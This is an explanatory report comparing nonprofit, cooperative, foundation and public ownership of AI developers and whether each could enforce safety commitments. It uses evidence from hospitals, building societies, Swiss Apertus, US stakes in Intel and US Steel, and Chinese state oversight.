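Private equity ownership of nursing homes raised deaths among short-stay patients, during the stay or in the following 90 days, by 11%. Nurse staffing also fell. This is strong evidence that an owner's incentives can cause deaths when quality is hard to see. It is weaker evidence for nonprofit ownership, because about 70% of American nursing homes are for-profit and the study mostly compares one kind of for-profit owner with another.

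Hospitals that changed their legal form offer a more direct comparison, but the findings conflict. Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan found in 2002 that when American hospitals became for-profit, staffing fell and profits rose. Deaths also rose in the first two years, but the harm then mostly faded. Hospitals that gave up for-profit status showed no similar harm. In 2014, Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 hospitals that had become for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 that had not. The converted hospitals' finances improved, with no detectable change in deaths or quality of care.

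One possible reason for the difference is that outsiders could judge hospitals' quality more easily by then. The US government began publishing hospitals' quality scores in the 2000s, and under Hansmann's theory, nonprofits lose their advantage as quality becomes easier to observe. For AI, this suggests that compulsory outside testing might achieve much of what a nonprofit owner would.

Nonprofits also respond to financial incentives. In the 1990s, California started to pay hospitals extra for treating many poor patients. Mark Duggan found that private nonprofit hospitals responded just as for-profit ones did, by taking the most profitable of these patients from public hospitals. The nonprofits put most of the new money into financial investments.

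#### Where the likeness to AI fails

Poor care in a nursing home harms the customer or a relative of the customer. Families complain, sue and warn others, and researchers can compare death rates. The worst harm from an AI model may fall on strangers while its customers are satisfied. It may also come as a single rare disaster, in which case researchers would have no earlier death rates to compare.

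An AI developer that delays building a more powerful model may lose its researchers to a rival within weeks, whereas a nonprofit hospital doesn't usually lose its doctors because it declines to become the most advanced in the world. A nonprofit's ban on distributing profits can also fail to remove the financial incentive to grow. By 2023, OpenAI's employees stood to gain from its growth, regardless of what the nonprofit's directors could take home.

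Some AI developers have remained nonprofits. The best known is the Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. It publishes the training data and code for its Olmo models as well as the weights, so outsiders can check far more than they can with Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. But because anyone can keep a copy, Ai2 couldn't withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous.

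Ai2 also works on a much smaller scale than Anthropic. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia announced $152 million in support for Ai2 over five years. Anthropic's long-term obligations for the year after September 2026 average about that much every 19 hours.

### Cooperatives and mutuals

A cooperative belongs to the people who work for it, buy from it or supply it. Each member usually has one vote regardless of how much money they have invested, but some farm cooperatives give more votes to members who deliver more crops. A mutual is similar but belongs to its customers, and is common in insurance and banking.

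Worker cooperatives last surprisingly well. Gabriel Burdín found that in Uruguay between 1997 and 2009, they were 29% less likely than conventional companies to close at any given time, after allowing for differences such as size and industry. In Italy, John Pencavel, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi found that cooperatives paid about 14% less than conventional companies, and that their wages varied more but their employment was steadier. Members seem to accept lower pay in bad times to save jobs. In principle, an AI developer owned by its staff could get through a long delay in the same way.

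The largest example is Mondragon, a group of cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country that began in 1956 and now has about 70,000 workers. Its members elect the people who oversee their managers and limit the gap between the highest and lowest pay. The group is structured to look after its members. When Fagor, its maker of household appliances, went bankrupt in 2013, the group found jobs or early retirement for most of Fagor's Basque members. Workers at Fagor's foreign subsidiaries weren't members and got no such help.

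Hansmann thinks cooperatives work best when members want the same things, as lawyers in a partnership or growers of the same crop mostly do. AI researchers, sales staff and safety testers might agree on pay but disagree bitterly about whether to release a model.

#### When members sell

Members can also give up the cooperative itself. British building societies were mutuals that took savings and lent for house purchases. A 1986 law let them become banks with shareholders if their members agreed. Ten of the largest did so between 1989 and 2000. In most cases, members voted to convert in return for free shares, which many could sell immediately for more than a thousand pounds. None of the ten is still an independent bank, and two, Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley, needed government rescues in 2008.

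Among the societies that resisted conversion was Nationwide, the largest building society, which is still a mutual. From 1997 it made new members agree to give any windfall from conversion to charity, which removed their financial reason to vote for it. A member-owned AI developer could copy this rule, which would be easier than recruiting members who would never be tempted by a windfall.

But an organization can stay mutual and still give its members little say in decisions. In 2024 Nationwide bought the bank Virgin Money for £2.9 billion without asking its members to vote.

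#### Cooperative AI

Proposals for cooperatives in AI have mostly been about data. In 2019 Thomas Hardjono and Alex Pentland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested that people could pool their personal data in cooperatives, which would bargain with the companies that want to use it. They said American credit unions, member-owned banks with about 100 million members in total, could do this. Such a cooperative could refuse to supply data to a developer that broke its promises, though this might have little effect on a developer with other sources of data.

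At least one AI cooperative is already operating. READ-COOP, based in Innsbruck, Austria, runs Transkribus, which uses AI to read historical handwriting. It has more than 200 members, mostly archives, libraries and universities. It grew out of an EU-funded research project, and its members started it in 2019 to keep the service going. They use the same tool for similar work, so they fit Hansmann's description of good co-owners. Their models are also tiny compared with Claude or ChatGPT and pose little danger.

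Huawei, the Chinese technology company, comes closest to being a well-funded, employee-owned AI developer. It makes AI chips and models, says it belongs to its employees, and spent about $25 billion on research and development in 2024 without a stock market listing. But Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued in 2019 that employees have only a contractual right to share profits, while a trade union committee holds almost all the stock. Huawei disputes this and says employees elect representatives who choose the board. Either way, profit sharing gives employees a reason to want growth but doesn't by itself let them stop a release.

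### Raising enough money

Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion before the banks bought extra shares. The table compares that amount with some of the largest sums that other owners have raised, spent or built up.

| Organisation | Form | Sum | Compared with Anthropic's listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2, support announced in 2025 | Nonprofit | $152 million | 0.2% |
| Carlsberg, share sale in 2008 | Foundation-controlled company | A little over $6 billion | 8% |
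| Novo Holdings, purchase of the drug manufacturer Catalent in 2024 | Foundation's investment company | $16.5 billion | 20% |
| Visa, listing in 2008 | Former cooperative of banks | $17.9 billion | 22% |
| OpenAI, funding round in early 2026 | Company under a nonprofit | $122 billion | 150% |
| State Farm, net worth at the end of 2024 | Mutual insurer | $145 billion | 178% |

State Farm, a mutual, has built up an enormous amount of capital, but it has had since 1922 to do so. Visa belonged to its member banks for decades and raised billions by giving up that ownership structure. Thomsen and colleagues say that a company suits foundation ownership only if it can pay for much of its own growth. Borrowing could be one way around this, since *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) argues that a foundation in control makes a company safer to lend to. But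 a frontier developer spending ahead of its revenue isn't the kind of cautious borrower that lenders like.

Asking members for the money doesn't work much better. To match Anthropic's listing, 100 million credit union members would each have to put in $813, while 10,000 employees would each have to put in $8.1 million.

OpenAI is the exception. It raised more in one private round than Anthropic did in the largest listing ever, so nonprofit control doesn't deter investors. But it did so only after the nonprofit had given up its claim to all profits above a cap. Carlsberg's foundation made a smaller concession of the same kind. Its charter had required it to own most of the brewer's stock, but in 2007 it got permission to reduce its stake to as little as 25% as long as it kept most of the votes. The share sale followed a year later. Foundations can raise money on a large scale if they sell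 rights to the profits and keep voting control, though investors will keep asking for a little more of the profits and the votes.

### Who each owner answers to

In the case of the rival's dangerous model, a cooperative's members would decide with their own interests in mind. Workers would be voting on their own pay and jobs, and customers on whether to get the better model, which most of them would probably want.

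A customer cooperative would also find it hard to police its members. Hansmann noticed that hardware shops often jointly own the brand they trade under, but fast-food restaurants rarely do. The owners of a fast-food brand must be willing to expel a restaurant that lets standards slip, and co-owners are bad at punishing one another. A cooperative of companies that use the same AI model might be just as reluctant to cut off a member who misused it.

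When everyone affected gets a seat, owners with very different interests tend to deadlock or spend their time building coalitions, even though the arrangement sounds fairer. Hansmann found that firms with more than a few owners almost always limit ownership to one kind of patron.

Foundations have the opposite problem, since they have no members to answer to. PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations* examines how their boards stay alert without outside owners. In Denmark, a public authority supervises the foundations, and they must follow a governance code or explain why they haven't. Elsewhere, other people may provide the oversight. *Foundation Owned Firms* (2020) found signs that employees have more power in foundation-owned German companies. At an AI developer, that power could help a safety team, or it could help the much larger number of colleagues who want to release products.

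The American case that Jones considers closest to OpenAI is the chocolate maker Hershey, which is controlled by a charitable trust for the benefit of a school for poor children. In 2002 the trustees decided to sell because nearly all the school's money was in one company. Hershey's share price jumped, but Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale because it might cost the area jobs. He won a temporary order, and the trustees gave up. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. The attorney general was supposed to protect the children's interests, but unlike the people of Hershey, they couldn't vote.

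## Compare public ownership

Foundations, nonprofits and cooperatives are all private owners, and each can sell its stake, change its legal form or change its priorities. Some critics of the AI companies prefer state ownership, because voters can at least replace a government. Public ownership ranges from a university owning a model to a government taking over a whole company. The table compares the main forms by whether they would let a government stop a private company from releasing a dangerous model.

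| Form | Example | Could the government stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly built model | Switzerland's Apertus | No, it controls only its own model |
| Public computing for researchers | The US National AI Research Resource | No, though researchers might detect a danger |
| Buying computing time from private sites | The EU's AI gigafactories | Only at those sites, and only if the contract allows it |
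| International laboratory | CERN, in physics | No, the member states control only their own laboratory |
| Ordinary shareholding | The US stake in Intel | Only with enough votes |
| Veto share | The US government's share in US Steel | Yes, if the veto covers releases |
| Nationalisation | No frontier developer so far | Yes |

### Switzerland's public model

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. According to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, the wider research programme started with more than 10 million hours of chip time and has 20 million Swiss francs from the group of federal institutes that includes both universities.

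Anyone can download the model's weights and inspect its training code and data, so some of its developers' promises are unusually easy to check. For example, they said they would leave out the work of authors who had opted out of AI training. They also tried to stop the model from reciting its training data. According to the technical report *Apertus* (2025), they tested this by inserting books into the data up to 128 times each. The finished model could recite only famous texts, such as Shakespeare's plays, which also appeared elsewhere in the data. Outsiders can repeat this test, which they could not do with Claude or ChatGPT.

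Openness also makes safety harder to maintain, because users can strip out a downloaded model's safeguards. The developers of Apertus therefore didn't try to make it resist users who trick it into giving harmful answers, and left that to whoever runs it. On HarmBench, a test of how often models comply with harmful requests, the larger Apertus model complied 32% of the time, compared with 22% for a model from the nonprofit Ai2 and 39% for one from Meta. The team also tested Apertus by hand for dangers such as help with weapons, and decided for itself that nothing justified delaying its release. So a public developer can judge its own model much as a private one does.

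Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, counts more than four million downloads of Apertus and at least 70 deployments, including one in the canton of Ticino, whose migration office needs to translate sensitive documents. But an engineer at a company that uses Apertus estimated that the model was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, said in CSCS (2026) that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

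#### The gap in computing power

A standard rule of thumb gives the computing needed to train a model from its number of weights and the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. For the larger Apertus model:

training operations ≈ 6 × 70 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens ≈ 6.3 × 10^24

The threshold in California's SB 53 is 10^26 operations, about 16 times as many as Apertus used. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released two months before Apertus, used about 5 × 10^26, or 80 times as many as Apertus. The Apertus team has never had to choose between keeping a safety promise and staying at the frontier, so its record is a poor guide to how a public developer would make that choice.

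Comparing the number of chips gives a similar result. Elon Musk gave the figure for xAI, and most of xAI's chips were of the same generation as the Swiss ones.

| Site | Status | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Alps, the Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus | Running in 2025 | 10,752 |
| Europe's most powerful public AI site | Running in 2026 | About 25,000 |
| Seven EU gigafactories, at the required minimum | Planned for about 2028 | 175,000 |
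| xAI's Colossus, in Memphis | Running in July 2025 | 230,000 |

The Apertus team had only part of Alps, about 6,000 chips. The European sites will have faster chips than xAI had in 2025, but private developers will have upgraded by then too.

### Public computing for outsiders

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) began piloting the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 to lend researchers computing power, data and models that their universities couldn't afford. The pilot has supported over 800 projects, according to the NSF. The agency is now making the resource permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to coordinate it. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the award doesn't cover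 buying computers. In 2023, a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on the resource over six years.

Independent researchers with enough computing power could help detect broken promises, for instance by showing that a released model is more dangerous than its developer reported. But computing power doesn't give them access to a company's unreleased models or internal test results. GovExec (2026) reports that NAIRR also relies on companies for some of the resources it lends, and that its partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, so researchers might hesitate to embarrass a company that supplies their project.

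California's version, CalCompute, has not been built. SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California. Under the California Government Code, a consortium of 14 people would design it: four from research institutions, three from labour unions, three ethicists or other public advocates, and four technical experts. None of this takes effect until the legislature funds it. The legislature had not done so by May 2026, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, and there has been no sign of funding since. The consortium's report is due on 1 January 2027.

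Public colleges in California are considering AI systems of their own. The community colleges have asked the state for $21 million, according to KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026). The University of California is considering a similar system, but in November it announced another deal to give its students ChatGPT.

#### Europe as a customer

The EU's plan is far larger. In July 2026, the EU invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, which are data centres for training and running advanced models. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) gives the expected budget as up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment. Only about €1 billion of the public money had been committed in July, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'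 in a €30bn bid to catch up* (2026). Bidding closed on 12 November, and the EU expects to choose the winners in early 2027.

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) explains that private consortia will build and operate the EU's AI gigafactories, while the EU and its member states buy computing time. The EU won't own these sites in the way Switzerland owns its Alps supercomputer. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public money as guaranteed demand for a business run commercially.

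A customer that large could insist on safety conditions in its contracts, such as a ban on training models that their developers haven't tested. Without one, the operators could presumably rent out the rest of their machines to any developer they liked. The chips will come mostly from American companies, so the US government might have more power over the sites than the EU does.

### A CERN for AI

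Scientists and politicians have often proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The psychologist Gary Marcus did so in 2017. Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, and it now has 25 members. Each member has one vote on CERN's governing council, however much it pays. The founding treaty requires CERN to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to make its results generally available.

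This design would solve two problems that the American companies have not. No single government could order the laboratory to build weapons, and no founder could rewrite its purpose, because a treaty would set that purpose. The ban on military work would be much firmer than Google's old pledge, which the company deleted on its own.

But CERN publishes its results because they are harmless, and an AI laboratory could not safely publish the weights of a model that helps people make biological weapons. CERN also has no commercial rivals. Its budget is well over a billion Swiss francs a year, while Anthropic's long-term obligations for the year after September 2026 are roughly forty times that. An underfunded AI laboratory would lose its researchers, and private developers would continue development without it.

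A 2023 proposal called the Multinational AGI Consortium would address the last problem by letting only one international laboratory develop the most advanced AI and imposing a moratorium everywhere else. Most of the enforcement would come from the moratorium, which states could agree to without building a laboratory. The moratorium would also be by far the hardest part to negotiate.

### State shares in private companies

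The US government has used shares in two ways to influence companies it doesn't run. In August 2025 it became one of the chipmaker Intel's largest shareholders, taking about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded Intel as grants. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

The more useful part of the deal is a penalty meant to keep Intel from giving up its factories. If Intel's share of its manufacturing business falls below 51% in the next five years, the government can buy another 5% of Intel, about 240 million shares, at $20 a share. If the stock stood at $40, the government would gain around $4.8 billion at the other shareholders' expense. An AI developer could accept a similar penalty for breaking its safety framework. At Anthropic's listing price, 5% of the company was worth about $75 billion, while the maximum fine for one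 violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

The US government holds a single share in US Steel that pays nothing but carries vetoes. It demanded the share in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The president can block US Steel from moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh, cutting promised investment or, for some years, closing certain plants. That September, the company told about 800 workers in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel there but keep paying them. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick warned the chief executive that the president would use the veto, and the company dropped the plan.

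This is close to what people usually want when they ask for an AI promise to be enforced. The company had made specific undertakings, an outsider noticed a threat to them, and the outsider could stop it without going to court. A similar share in an AI developer could require the company to get the government's consent before releasing a model above the company's own danger threshold. The government would not have to prove to a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, which Anthropic's draft bill would require.

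However, the veto is only as reliable as the person who holds it. Donald Trump controls the US Steel share while he is president, and then it passes to two government departments. A president also loses votes when plants visibly close, but may not lose any over a secret weakness in a model's safeguards. A president who wanted American AI to move faster could approve every release, or approve one in exchange for a favour.

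### Proposals for a public stake in AI developers

In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI And xAI* (2026). The idea had precedent, since his administration had already bought stakes in more than twenty companies in other industries, according to LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*.

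Two weeks later Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create the AI sovereign wealth fund he had called for. Newsday reports that companies would pay a one-time 50% tax, in stock, once their yearly AI sales reached $200 million. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders' office, describes a seven-member commission whose members the president would nominate from a bipartisan list and the Senate would confirm. The commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public.

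Owning half of the stock would not give the commission control of every developer. If it received only Class A shares in Anthropic, it could not outvote the founders, and the trust would still choose most of the directors. At OpenAI, the Foundation would still appoint the directors. The commission could block a release at either company only if the law also overrode the company's charter or gave the commission a veto.

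Sam Altman made a much milder proposal that each leading AI company give 5% of its stock to a US public fund, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026) presents the proposal as a way to ease political pressure over AI's risks and who gets the profits. A 5% stake would share some of the profits without enforcing anything, and it might make the government slightly less willing to adopt rules that lower the value of its shares.

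Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that public stakes also bring "civic dividends" that critics overlook. But cash dividends could make a safety pause unpopular. Sanders's fund would start by paying out 5% of $7 trillion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. If a long pause in AI development cut the payment by a quarter, everyone would lose about $250 and know why. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund. Its governor halved the payment in 2016 and became very unpopular, and his elected successor had promised larger payments.

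### Taking over a developer

Nationalisation would give the state all the power that founders, trusts and shareholders have now. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would be running a project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought a startup could not protect such a system from spies and could not be trusted to command it.

A president probably couldn't take an AI company into public ownership without Congress. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for what it takes. Anthropic alone was worth $1.5 trillion at its listing, about a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year.

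Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, argued in 2024 against merging Western developers into one project, mainly because they worried it would concentrate too much power. With several private developers, the government can regulate them, they can expose one another's failures, and an employee who objects can go elsewhere. A single state project would lose most of these checks. It could no longer excuse a dangerous release by claiming that a domestic rival was about to release something just as dangerous, but it could make the same claim about a foreign rival.

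### Whether public owners obey the rules

If the state owned a developer, another part of the state would have to make it follow safety law. The best evidence on how well this works comes from American environmental law, which applies to both public and private facilities. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares the two, controlling for differences such as size, local poverty and earlier inspections.

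| | Power plants and hospitals | Water utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Clean Air Act, 2000 to 2011 | Safe Drinking Water Act, 2010 to 2013 |
| Facilities | 4,111, of which 13% were public | 4,277, of which 89% were public |
| Violations by public facilities | 9% more likely to be breaking the rules, and 20% more likely to be doing so seriously | 14% more health violations, and 29% more failures to test or report properly |
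| Punishment of public violators | About 20% less likely to be fined | 3% less likely to face formal action, which could be chance |

Konisky and Teodoro give a political explanation. A private company can often pass compliance costs on to customers, but a public manager has to ask politicians for higher charges or a bigger budget. Breaking the rules is also less risky for a public body. A fine takes money from the same public that the regulator is meant to protect, and a regulator can hardly close a city's only water supply. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, then got an exemption from Congress.

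The differences are modest. The 9% figure means about 12% of public plants and hospitals were breaking the rules in a given year instead of 11%. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other type of facility under the Clean Air Act, the gap in violations was no longer statistically clear. The 29% figure is their most convincing result, because managers almost entirely control whether a utility tests its water on time but may have less control over the water's quality.

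A government-run AI laboratory would have a larger budget than a town waterworks and get more attention from national leaders. But a government that thought the laboratory vital to national security would be even less willing to close it. The plants that made America's nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. They polluted their surroundings for decades, largely in secret, and in 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department for past violations at a uranium plant. Congress changed the hazardous waste law later that year so that states could impose such fines. Any law creating a public AI developer would need a similar clause from the start.

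Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) mentions stronger incentives and more help for public agencies as alternatives to privatization. Konisky and Teodoro don't conclude that governments should sell everything.

### Democratic control and its dangers

Supporters of public AI object that nobody elected the founders of the private companies. Sanders says that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down". The security expert Bruce Schneier has called for publicly built models that are accountable to voters as well as the market. The supporters have a point, and no trust or charter resolves it. People harmed by a model can vote against a government, but they have no vote at Anthropic or Meta and can't sue over how the directors balance interests.

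Elections, however, are a poor way to enforce a single promise, because they happen every few years and are decided by many other issues. Voters also can't judge what they aren't allowed to know, so Schneier's case is most convincing for open models such as Apertus. A government would probably classify a model with dangerous abilities, and the public would then know less about it than about Claude.

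State ownership looks most dangerous in military use and surveillance. When the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on both, the company could refuse and go to court. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have replaced the managers and removed the limits without anyone outside knowing. Congress and the courts could still object, but nationalisation would remove the extra check of a private company that can refuse.

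Politicians might also interfere in what models say. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models free of what he called "woke" bias. A government that owned the developer wouldn't need to rely on its purchasing power. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected more broadly to the Intel deal, warning that the company would start making decisions for political rather than commercial reasons. At an AI developer, that could improve or worsen safety, since the commercial choice is often to release the model.

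### State direction in China

China's government has a great deal of power over ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek, though all three AI developers belong mainly to private shareholders. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a seat on its board, and another took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. Like the US government's share in US Steel, these stakes matter because of the rights attached to them.

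Most of the state's power doesn't depend on shares. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and those that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. To pass the tests in a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and answer nearly all of a sample of harmless ones. These requirements are far more exact than anything in SB 53.

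The government can also act quickly and without a published rule. In November 2020 it stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised the regulators in a speech. In September 2025 the internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips, according to the Financial Times.

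The Chinese state can detect a breach, rule on it and punish it, and no founder can remove the officials who do so. But it uses this power for its own priorities. A 2017 law requires companies to support intelligence work, and a Chinese developer that had promised never to assist with surveillance would have little hope of defending that promise in court the way Anthropic did in California.

The state has been less active in holding developers to their own safety promises. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company uses only internally, however dangerous. Beijing could easily have made Z.ai publish the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. But Z.ai made that promise to foreign governments, and Beijing doesn't appear to have considered itself responsible for enforcing it.
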